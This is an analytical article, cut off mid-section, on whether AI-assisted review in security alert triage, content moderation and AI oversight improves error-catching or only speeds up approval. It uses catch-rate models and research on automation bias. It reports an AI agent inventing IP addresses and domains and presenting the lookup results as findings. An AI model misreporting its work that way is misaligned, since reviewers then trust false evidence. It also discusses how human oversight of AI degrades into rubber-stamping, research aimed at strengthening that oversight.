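# Does AI-assisted review raise the capacity of human oversight or only its speed?

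## What is AI-assisted review, and what would it mean to raise its capacity?

AI-assisted review is human judgement of items that a model has already filtered, ranked, summarised or given a verdict on. Security analysts use it to review alerts about possible attacks, content moderators use it to review posts that users or software have flagged, and people who train or supervise AI systems use it to review those systems' output. The items tend to arrive faster than people can examine them unaided, and a model's help usually lets a reviewer finish more of them. This does not necessarily mean that the reviewer also finds more of the mistakes, which is much harder to see from outside.

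### One alert and one reported post

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and investigates alerts. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that SOCs receive from a few dozen alerts a day in a smaller company to tens of thousands in a large organisation, and that most are false alarms.

Elastic, a company that sells search and security software, has described how its own security operations center handles an alert. When a detection rule fires, and before any analyst looks, software fetches the engineers' instructions for investigating that rule, some personnel data on the employee involved (a person who joined in the past 90 days or will leave in the next 90 counts as higher risk), and analysts' conclusions on the same rule from the past 30 days. One AI agent looks for patterns in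 this history. Another runs further searches and gives a verdict, with a confidence between 0 and 100% and a reason of at most 50 words. A third summarizes all this in a comment on the case and a message in the team's chat channel.

The analyst sees a verdict, a confidence figure and a reason on one line, with a summary of one or two sentences below. The summarising agent's prompt specifies text "for an analyst who has 5 seconds", without jargon or hedging. Clicking the message's "Close Case: AI Correct" button assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closing notes, tags the case and closes it. Elastic reports that its analysts now clear most alerts with a single click. The five seconds is a design target rather than a measured review time, but the process Elastic describes doesn't require analysts to take longer.

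A reported post takes a similar route. Software scans what people publish and immediately deletes whatever it confidently classes as a violation. The rest, including most of what users report, goes to trained moderators. It usually has to wait, because services have too few reviewers for the volume, according to Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Ofcom notes that services commonly let algorithms order the queue. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes how 25 professional moderators at Snapchat reviewed posts in a study. The moderator saw the post, a question asking whether it broke the platform's policy, and two buttons, one for each answer. In some rounds the screen also showed an explanation, either the text of the relevant rule or labels on the offending words, marking for instance the target and the dehumanising comparison. The moderators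 spent about 18 seconds on a post on average. Without explanations, the fastest averaged under 7 seconds and the slowest 45.

### Four kinds of help

The analyst and the moderator both finish with a click, but the software has done different things for them beforehand, so they have different things to check.

The biggest saving comes from removing items from the queue. Where Meta's technology can analyse a piece of content, the company lets it act on the content, or leave it alone, without a person. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company put the share of its content review done by AI at 50% and expected that share to grow by the end of the year. Reviewers spend no time on an item removed from the queue, but they also don't see it to check it. A wrongly deleted post comes back for review only if its author appeals,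 and a wrongly dismissed report may never come back. *Facebook's content-review black hole* (Axios, 2023) quotes a message telling some users who had reported a post that the company had not been able to review their report because of the high volume it received. People can still check the filter by sampling the items it disposed of.

Ranking, by contrast, directs reviewers' time to the items that matter most, though each item takes as long to judge as before. Meta orders posts by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. The company says that under its earlier system, reviewers spent the vast majority of their time on user reports, and so spent too much of it on posts that were trivial or plainly allowed. A moderator with a ranked queue still sees the whole post. The errors to worry about are harmful posts ranked too low, because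 if reports keep arriving faster than staff can review them, a post ranked low enough will in practice never be reviewed.

AI can also help by gathering evidence. An analyst working by hand looks up addresses and log entries in several separate tools. Albanese and colleagues built an agent that does this for a university security operations centre. It reads the ticket, queries a public threat database and the centre's own logs, and writes up what it found. The analyst no longer has to search but still has to judge the case, and must now also check whether the evidence is genuine and whether anything is missing. In a trial on ten real tickets, the agent found relevant intelligence for eight. On the other two it produced invented or irrelevant indicators. Sometimes it made up internet addresses, file fingerprints or domain names, ran them through the lookup tools and reported the results. Ten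 tickets are far too few to give an error rate, but the trial does show that these errors happen, and they are hard to catch because a report built on a made-up address can look much like any other. Summaries are also this kind of help, and the analyst can't tell from a summary alone what it left out.

The last kind of assistance is recommending a verdict, which saves the reviewer thinking. The reviewer only has to check whether the verdict is right, but checking it properly takes much of the work the recommendation was supposed to save, and agreeing takes far less effort.

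Products often combine these kinds of assistance, as Elastic's pipeline does with evidence and a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested them separately in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked paid online raters to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate, and compared the results on sentences where an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Raters who saw only the fact-checker's search results and quotations were more accurate than unaided raters. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided raters on the sentences it had got wrong. A result about "AI assistance" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind the reviewers had.

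### What to count

*Throughput* is the number of items a reviewer signs off in a given time. A moderator who spends 18 seconds on each post signs off about 200 posts an hour.

*Real review capacity* is the number of errors human review removes in a given time, minus the number it introduces. If that moderator corrects nine wrong verdicts in an hour but overturns two correct ones, the capacity is seven errors an hour, regardless of how many posts were reviewed.

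*Catch rate* is the probability that a reviewer notices and corrects a wrong AI verdict. An analyst who reopens six of the ten break-ins that a model labelled harmless has a catch rate of 60%.

A *wrongful override* occurs when a reviewer reverses a correct AI verdict. For example, a moderator might restore a threatening post that the software had rightly taken down.

*Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong: the analyst closes a real intrusion because the summary called it a routine scan.

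*Underreliance* means rejecting correct AI output. When the agents at Elastic were correct only about 60% of the time, analysts stopped reading the summaries, including the correct ones.

That last example shows that underreliance includes more than wrongly overriding the AI. An analyst who ignores a correct summary and investigates from scratch may well reach the same verdict and lose only time. Overreliance is complicated in a different way, because people also make mistakes without assistance. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters correctly judged only 61.5% of the sentences on which the AI had erred. Blaming the assistant for every error on those sentences would overstate its influence, so the researchers counted overreliance only where assisted raters did worse than unaided ones.

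Throughput is easy to read from a log, but measuring the other quantities requires knowing which verdicts were wrong, and ordinary records seldom contain that. Elastic reports that the correctness of its AI verdicts rose from 60% to 92% once the agents had more context. It measures correctness as agreement between the AI verdict and the reason the analyst gave for closing the case. Elastic added the one-click button after it had improved the agents, so the button probably does not explain the rise. Since then, however, when an analyst clicks the button without checking the case, the figure still counts the AI verdict as correct. The click also goes into the case history, which the agents are instructed to treat as the truth the next time the rule fires.

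### Two meanings of "scalable oversight"

Companies that build AI models have a particular reason to want models to help people judge other models. They train models partly on human ratings, which push the model towards the kind of answer that people rated well. If raters miss errors, training rewards answers that merely look good. Across the full set of 1,918 sentences that Jain and colleagues used, individual raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time in the first round, while the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time.

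Scalable oversight is the name for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two well-known definitions. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The later definition is about difficulty, and much research has followed it. For example, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses weaker AI systems as overseers to estimate how likely oversight is to succeed as the overseen system grows more capable than its overseer.

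When the overseer is a person, the plan assumes that an AI assistant helps them catch errors they would otherwise have missed. If the assistant mostly makes people agree faster, the training signal takes less time to produce but is no better. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an experimental paper on human judges, stresses how hard it is to usefully help people who can see the output of an AI known to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", as any assistant worth using would be.

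The phrase can also refer to volume. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable oversight" can also mean spreading oversight across many inputs. The pressure now comes from volume. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the constraint inside the firm. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the amount of AI output threatens to overwhelm human review long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to follow. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also know of no literature on scaling human oversight to such volumes.

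The two senses need different measures of success, so confusing them does harm. Success on difficulty means that people catch errors they couldn't catch before. Counting approvals is a tempting way to measure volume, but the count can rise even when reviewers catch fewer errors. A tool that lets an engineer approve ten times as many code changes has scaled oversight in the volume sense, even if the engineer no longer finds anything wrong with them. A company could then truthfully announce that its oversight had kept pace with its models.

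### Freed attention or replaced attention

There are two accounts of what assistance does to the person in the chair.

The hopeful view is that AI-assisted review frees people's attention for hard cases. Meta says that better technology has let its reviewers concentrate on "severe, viral, nuanced, novel and complex content", where people tend to decide better than machines. In March, Meta (2026) said that AI would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic material, while people would keep the most serious decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Albanese and colleagues argue that once a security analyst has the relevant data in view, it is often quite clear what the attackers did, and that the hard part is finding that data in a mass of logs. If that is right, people should catch more when a machine finds the data and leaves them to interpret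 it, which they are good at.

The rival account is that assistance replaces attention. The reviewer treats the model's verdict as a check already made and looks less hard or not at all, so review becomes a formality. There is a large, long-standing body of psychological research on why people do this. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, argues that mandatory human oversight can provide false assurance when reviewers are unable to do the checking. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless.

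The hopeful account of AI-assisted review assumes that reviewers keep the time the AI saves, but managers decide that, and they can instead lengthen the queue or shrink the team. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (November 2026) relayed complaints that Meta employees had made to the *Guardian* about "skeleton teams", some at half their former size, and about AI systems that missed nuance and removed posts they should have left up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. The complaints and Meta's figures could both be true. The figures compare the AI with human reviewers, and don't measure whether the remaining reviewers catch more of the AI's errors than they used to.

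Higher throughput doesn't show whether AI assistance has freed reviewers' attention or replaced it. The difference shows in how they handle the items that ought to be slow. If an analyst closes forty routine alerts in a few minutes and then spends an hour on the one where the evidence does not fit the verdict, assistance has freed the analyst's attention, but if that alert also takes five seconds, assistance has replaced it.

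## How can review get faster while no more errors are caught?

Whether a faster reviewer removes more errors depends on four numbers: the share of the AI's verdicts that are wrong (e), the share of those errors that the reviewer catches (c), the share of correct verdicts that the reviewer wrongly overrides (w), and the minutes the reviewer spends on each item (t).

### The human contribution per item

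A share e of the items carry a wrong verdict, and the reviewer corrects a share c of those. The rest carry a correct verdict, and the reviewer spoils a share w of them. The human contribution per item is therefore

e·c − (1 − e)·w

Real review capacity is the reviewer's contribution per item multiplied by the number of items reviewed in a given time. If the contribution is zero, the results contain as many errors as if nobody had reviewed them, even if the reviewer works ten times as fast. If it is negative, each extra item reviewed makes the results worse.

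The reviewer's contribution is positive only if c/w exceeds (1 − e)/e, where c is the share of the AI's errors the reviewer catches, w is the share of its correct verdicts the reviewer wrongly overrides, and e is the AI's error rate. The reviewer must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a correct one if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and more than 99 times as likely if it is wrong 1% of the time. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct verdicts has a ratio of 70, which reduces total errors with the first AI but increases them with the second.

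*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, in tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe actions by AI systems. On 12.7% of the items, the most common answer among three unaided raters was right and the answer from Anthropic's model Sonnet was wrong. The reverse happened on 15.5%. If the raters' answers had replaced the model's, they would have corrected 12.7% of the verdicts and spoiled 15.5%, lowering accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%. These raters hadn't seen the model's answers, so they weren't reviewing them, but the effect of review on accuracy is likewise the share of verdicts corrected minus the share spoiled.

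Counting only the errors a reviewer catches can be misleading, because the reviewer may also reject correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. The models caught over 99% of the errors. But one of them also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% when they came with a detailed account of how they had been reached. In a queue where 5% of verdicts are wrong, an overseer with that 96% rate would correct 5 verdicts in every hundred and overturn 91 that were right.

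### The break-even rule

The number of errors a reviewer catches per hour is 60·e·c/t. Suppose assistance cuts the time per item from t0 to t1, and the catch rate goes from c0 to c1. With the same AI and the same mix of items, errors caught per hour fall if

c1/c0 < t1/t0

An analyst who spends half as long on each alert must keep at least half of the old catch rate per alert to catch as many errors per hour as before. This rule covers only catches. Replacing the catch rate, c, with the whole human contribution gives the rule for real review capacity, provided that contribution was positive to begin with.

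How likely a reviewer is to fall below break-even depends on how much the minutes spent checking helped to find errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search, in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. That chance rises fastest in the early minutes. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a curve of the same shape, but assumes that some errors stay hidden however long anyone looks.

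On a curve like this, shorter checks always catch more errors per minute than longer ones. By the formula, an analyst who catches 70% of errors in 8 minutes would catch about 30% in 2.4 minutes. That is 43% as many errors in 30% of the time, so an analyst who rushes and uses the saved time to check more alerts catches more errors per hour. If review gets faster and no more errors are caught, something other than a shorter search must be the cause.

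One possible explanation is that each review includes a fixed setup time. If opening the alert and working out what it is about takes one minute of every review, the same calculation gives a catch rate of 21% at 2.4 minutes, which is almost exactly break-even. The other possibility is that the reviewer stops searching, reads the AI's verdict and agrees with it. The remaining minutes then no longer help catch errors, but you can't tell that from the review time alone.

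The curve is an assumption, and the evidence on real reviewers is mixed. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of radiologists reading bowel scans, found that those who spent 16% longer on scans they judged normal had a detection rate only about 1% higher. If that applied to a single radiologist, halving the time would reduce detections only slightly. But the study compared different radiologists, and the faster ones may have been better. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. Afterwards they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

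### An invented example: 200 alerts in one shift

The numbers in this example are made up. A security operations centre gets 200 alerts a day, each with an AI verdict. Of these verdicts, 10 (5%) are wrong and 190 are correct. One analyst works a 480-minute shift.

A careful check takes 8 minutes per alert, so the analyst checks only 60 of the 200 alerts, which we can treat as a random sample. For the other 140, the AI's verdict is final. A fast check takes 2.4 minutes, which lets the analyst cover all 200. The last column shows the same fast shift if the analyst wrongly overrides the AI half as often.

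| | Careful (c = 0.7, w = 0.01) | Fast (c = 0.2, w = 0.02) | Fast (c = 0.2, w = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 60 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong verdicts among them | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Errors added | 0.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Net errors removed | 1.5 | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Errors left among all 200 | 8.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 |

Throughput more than triples, but the analyst catches slightly fewer errors. The break-even rule gives the same answer, because the catch-rate ratio (0.29) is below the time ratio (0.30).

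In the middle column, the fast shift also leaves more errors than the 10 the AI would leave on its own, because the analyst now handles 190 correct verdicts instead of 57 and wrongly overrides 2% of them. Halving that rate would leave 9.9 errors, so a full day's work would remove a tenth of an error. Each percentage point of w, the wrongful override rate, adds 1.9 errors here, about as many as the fast analyst catches. An estimate of w that is off by a point could therefore make a useless process look harmful, or the reverse.

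To match the careful shift, the fast analyst would need a catch rate of 34% if w is 0.01, or 53% if w is 0.02. Both are well below 70%, so fast review can be worth more than careful review even if it is worse on each item.

### What the totals hide

A manager who sees only the log would prefer the fast shift, with 200 alerts reviewed instead of 60 and 5.8 verdicts overturned instead of 2.7. Most of the extra overturns are mistakes, though they look like vigilance. Naito similarly points out that institutions reviewing large volumes learn only of the errors their reviewers detect, while undetected errors increase with volume.

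The errors that remain after the careful shift are also easier to follow up. Of those 8.5, 7 are in alerts known to be unopened, so a second analyst could start there tomorrow. After the fast shift, an analyst has signed off on all 11.8, so nobody has a reason to look again. In a system such as Elastic's, these mistakes also enter the case history that guides later verdicts.

The table counts a missed attack and a false alarm as one error each, but the value of fast review depends on which errors it catches and which it adds. If the two errors caught in the fast shift were attacks the AI had labelled harmless, and the 3.8 errors added were harmless alerts the analyst sent on for needless investigation, then fast review is better than no review when a missed attack does more than 1.9 times as much harm as a needless investigation. Most security teams would put the ratio far higher. But if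 the analyst's wrongful overrides closed alerts about real attacks that the AI had flagged, the shift did much more damage than one would expect from the −1.8.

Lijo calculates how much later work an error would have to cause for careful checking to be worthwhile, rather than assuming a figure. In the example, checking all 200 alerts carefully would take 1,600 minutes and leave 4.9 errors. Fast checking (with w at 0.02) saves 1,120 of those minutes but leaves 6.9 more errors, so it is worthwhile only if each extra error takes less than about 162 minutes to deal with later. That may well be true for a mislabelled spam message, but it almost certainly isn't for an intruder left inside a company's network.

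These figures exclude alerts that a filter removed before the analyst's shift began. Suppose the 200 alerts were what remained of 2,000 after software closed the other 1,800 with an error rate of 0.5%. That would add 9 errors, nearly as many as in the analyst's queue, and the analyst would never see them.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of SNAP, the United States' food-assistance programme. It compares a system in which people review only the cases an AI flags with one that also includes ordinary review of unflagged cases. Even if the AI flags every error of the kinds it can detect, reviewing only flagged cases brings 21 jurisdictions to the target, compared with 27 for the combination. Improving detection of those kinds of error does not help reviewers find the kinds the AI cannot detect.

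### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which describes decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates two possible causes of a falling catch rate. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* uses the example of someone who looks out of the window each morning and drives to work if it looks like rain, or cycles if it doesn't. *Sensitivity* is how well the person can tell a rainy sky from a dry one. The *threshold* is how dark the sky must be before they take the car. Two people may read the sky equally well and still make different mistakes, because the cautious one drives on dry days and the careless one cycles in the rain.

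*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. The event to detect, which was rain in the earlier example, is now a wrong verdict. A reviewer who reverses a wrong verdict scores a hit, and one who reverses a correct verdict raises a false alarm, so c is the hit rate and w is the false-alarm rate.

If a reviewer demands more evidence before reversing a verdict, c and w both fall. If the reviewer becomes worse at telling wrong verdicts from correct ones, c falls and w rises. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, warn that psychologists studying long watch-keeping tasks have often measured only the detection rate, so they couldn't tell whether people had become less sensitive or had only changed how much evidence they required.

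In the invented shift, c drops from 70% to 20% while w doubles. A stricter threshold alone can't produce that. The standard measure of sensitivity, d′, falls from about 2.9 to 1.2. It is the distance between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate after converting both to positions on a normal curve. The analyst needs more time or better evidence, because being told to be more suspicious would raise w as well as c, and with 190 correct verdicts in the queue, the added errors could easily outnumber the extra catches.

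Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that, for people checking AI-assisted work, the right threshold for reversing a verdict depends on how often the AI errs and how bad each kind of mistake is. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and missing an error is as bad as reversing a correct verdict, a reviewer should reverse a verdict only on evidence at least 19 times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If missing an error is 19 times as bad, at the same error rate, any evidence that makes an error more likely is enough. Two teams using the same AI could therefore be right to set very different thresholds.

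### Why overall accuracy misleads

Many studies of AI assistance report how accurate people were with and without it. For yes-or-no verdicts, the accuracy of a reviewed item is

(1 − e) + e·c − (1 − e)·w

which is the AI's own accuracy plus the human contribution. Someone who agrees with everything has c and w both at zero, and scores 1 − e. In the invented example, an analyst who clicked "agree" 200 times without reading anything would be 95% accurate. The fast analyst, who did read the alerts, would be 94.1% accurate.

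If people are less accurate than the AI, an interface that makes them agree with it more often will tend to raise their accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a signal detection model of how people take advice. In the model, accepting more advice helps when the AI is the better judge but can hurt when the person is. A gain in accuracy from such an interface is therefore weak evidence that anyone is catching errors.

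In one condition of the study by Shi and colleagues, a Gemini model broke each question into smaller ones and suggested answers where it was confident, which people could edit. On the items Gemini got wrong when it worked alone, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, so people caught about 40% fewer of these errors. Overall accuracy still rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, because Gemini got more items right than wrong, and accuracy on those it got right rose by 11.5 points.

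Putting these figures into the formula gives a human contribution of about −1 error per hundred items without assistance and +1 with it. If every error costs the same, that's a real gain, and it came entirely from fewer wrongful overrides. But plain agreement with Gemini would already have scored about 63.4%, which is more than the unaided raters managed. An organisation that employs reviewers as a safeguard against the AI's mistakes has got a weaker safeguard and a better average. (The researchers caution that they compared conditions without establishing that the assistance caused the differences.)

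Accuracy can rise without reviewers catching fewer errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people a model's two best candidate answers, and looked at 122 items on which the AI had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second rise was too small to distinguish from chance. The assistance seems to have made people less likely to override the AI when it was right, without much changing how often they caught its errors.

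AI assistance can make review faster without changing overall accuracy, yet still change which errors people make. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. People who got an AI recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision, about 40% less than the 48.5 seconds taken by people who could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly. But the recommendations led people to require less evidence before saying a theme was present, so they missed fewer real themes but accepted more false ones. People with more knowledge of the task shifted just as much. The time saved is a real gain if both mistakes are equally harmful, but Benk and Miller compare the task to forensic analysts matching suspects, where one of the mistakes is a false accusation.

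### When speed does raise capacity

Speed helps most when the time saved was not being spent on judgement. Suppose the careful analyst spent 5.6 of the 8 minutes per alert looking up addresses and log entries, and software now does that part. If c stays at 0.7 and w at 0.01, the analyst can review all 200 alerts in one shift, catch 7 errors and introduce 1.9 new ones. That leaves 4.9 errors instead of 8.5, and real review capacity more than triples along with throughput. This requires the software's evidence to be as good as what the analyst would have found, and the made-up addresses in the trial by Albanese and colleagues show that this can't be assumed.

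Catching slightly fewer errors can also be acceptable if assistance prevents enough other mistakes. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns court cases that one side has not contested, the gains from correct advice outweighed the losses from overreliance.

Review time plus expected rework must also be less than the time the task would take by hand, a condition set out by Bartolucci and Vivo. In their example, a task takes an hour by hand, and reviewing an AI draft of it takes half an hour. But 15% of the drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that later requires extra work, which raises the average to 0.85 hours per task. Timing only the review would suggest a saving of 50%, but the actual saving is 15%.

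The same model shows why a busy team may not get the benefit. Time spent on one draft delays everything behind it, so as the queue grows, it makes sense for reviewers to skip drafts that seem fairly safe and spend less time on the others. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common in one calculation, the queue got more congested, and the risk at which a draft was worth checking rose from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers would then let a draft through unchecked even if it had nearly a one-in-three chance of being wrong. They would be responding sensibly to a workload that somebody else set, not acting out of bias or laziness.

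Finally, review can get faster and catch fewer errors because the AI makes fewer. If the AI's error rate halves and the catch rate stays the same, the reviewer finds half as many errors without being any less effective. Lijo works out how long a sensible worker should check, given the AI's error rate and the time lost to a mistake. If it takes an average of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with one that escapes, checking stops being worthwhile once the AI errs less than about 0.85% of the time. Above that level, the worker lets through errors in about 0.85% of tasks whether the AI is wrong on 10% of them or on 2%. The better AI saves about eight minutes of checking per task, but the finished work has no fewer errors. The saved time is a real gain if it goes to other items that need checking.

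All this assumes that the worker knows the error rate. If the AI is wrong on 10% of tasks and the worker believes it is wrong on 1%, the worker spends about 12 fewer minutes per task, but the extra errors bring the overall loss to 33.5 minutes. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer checking figures in company briefs. When the reviewer had the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. Told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs.

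## Why do people check less carefully after a machine has judged?

If an AI rarely errs, light checking can be the best use of a reviewer's time. But in some psychology experiments, people with a machine's help missed things that almost everyone noticed without it. Several mechanisms could cause this, and each leads to different mistakes in a review queue, so a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

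### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on it in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students ran a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid sometimes failed, but that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid got 88 right, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

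When the aid gave no alert, the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, while the unaided students missed 0.18. Psychologists call it an error of omission when a person doesn't act because the machine raised no alarm. An error of commission means following a machine's wrong instruction. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions, even though a gauge or map on the same screen contradicted the aid, and 23% of them followed all six.

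Even so, the aided students gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68. A student who always followed the aid would have scored 88, so the aided students' own judgement added only two-thirds of a correct response per hundred events. In effect, they corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 errors but went wrong on about five of the 88 events it had got right.

Students who later agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map had made more errors of both kinds. This correlation among 39 people can't show that feeling less responsible caused the errors, but it fits the idea that these students treated monitoring as someone else's job.

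In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, all with the aid. Neither a second person nor the word "Verify" next to each instruction made a measurable difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify instructions had no reliable effect either. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 out of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but did not reduce errors of omission. One likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something to check, while nothing prompts them to look at the gauges when an instruction is missing.

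Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research, along with work on complacency, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. They found that it appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects both experts and novices, and that practice alone does not eliminate it. They also found automation bias in experts, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. In Skitka's second experiment, students who knew about the errors still followed more than four in ten of the wrong instructions, which is compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate.

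*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the idea to AI and warns that automation bias can erode people's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Jain and colleagues' raters made errors of commission when they accepted the fact-checker's wrong verdicts.

If an AI labels a security alert "harmless" when the log shows a break-in, the analyst may accept the label, which is an error of commission. Training might help prevent that. If the AI's summary leaves out the log entry that shows the break-in, the analyst may miss it, which is an error of omission. Skitka's results suggest that training would help much less in this case, because the analyst would have to look for evidence without any sign on the screen that it exists.

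### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by asking volunteers whether pictures of jumbled objects contained a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. No machine advised them, and they had no time limit.

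Some of those misses may have been hasty key presses, since people can catch such slips when they get a chance to correct their last answer. But radiologists show a similar pattern at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service. They spread them over nine months to keep cancer at about 1% of what the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, where half the cases were cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

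The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the six radiologists knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated when the scans seemed to come from real patients. Under the standard signal detection model, the fall in hits from 88% to 70% should have cut false alarms from 27% to about 10% if radiologists had only become more reluctant to call a scan suspicious. False alarms fell only to 20%, so something else about the setting probably mattered too.

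*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "nothing there", by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Even so, a shift in this direction is one of the more consistent findings in the field.

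The rare target for someone reviewing AI verdicts is a wrong verdict, and a better AI makes it rarer. Suppose Wolfe's miss rates applied to a queue of 1,000 items. If the AI were wrong on 10% of them, the reviewer would catch 84 errors and miss 16. If it were wrong on 1%, the reviewer would catch seven and miss three. The better AI would leave far fewer mistakes, but each error it made would be nearly twice as likely to get past the reviewer, who would still have to read all 1,000 items to catch seven errors.

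How often each kind of error occurs matters, as well as the total number of errors. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of a luggage-screening phone game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A moderator might therefore stay alert to the AI's common mistakes with sarcasm and still miss a type of mistake that occurs once in a thousand posts.

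The effect may be weaker in review queues than in laboratories, because reviewers seldom learn whether they were right. In experiments, the shift was larger when people got this feedback after every trial, and Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers teaches people to expect nothing. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even drift the opposite way and count more borderline cases as targets when real ones become scarce. A reviewer who did this would start reversing correct verdicts. But the lack of feedback can't be relied on to keep reviewers alert, since the radiologists in the clinic did not hear after every scan whether they had been right, and they still missed 30% of the cancers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

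### Alert fatigue

In both of these cases people do too little because a machine's output, or their own experience, leads them to think nothing is wrong. In hospitals the problem is the opposite. Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs interact badly or a patient has an allergy, and doctors mostly dismiss the warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports an average override rate of 79.8% for drug-interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

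The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts after seeing many, most of them false or unimportant. This could happen in at least two ways. Doctors may have too much to deal with, or they may have seen the same message so often that they no longer notice it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The records covered three and a half years and included about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts.

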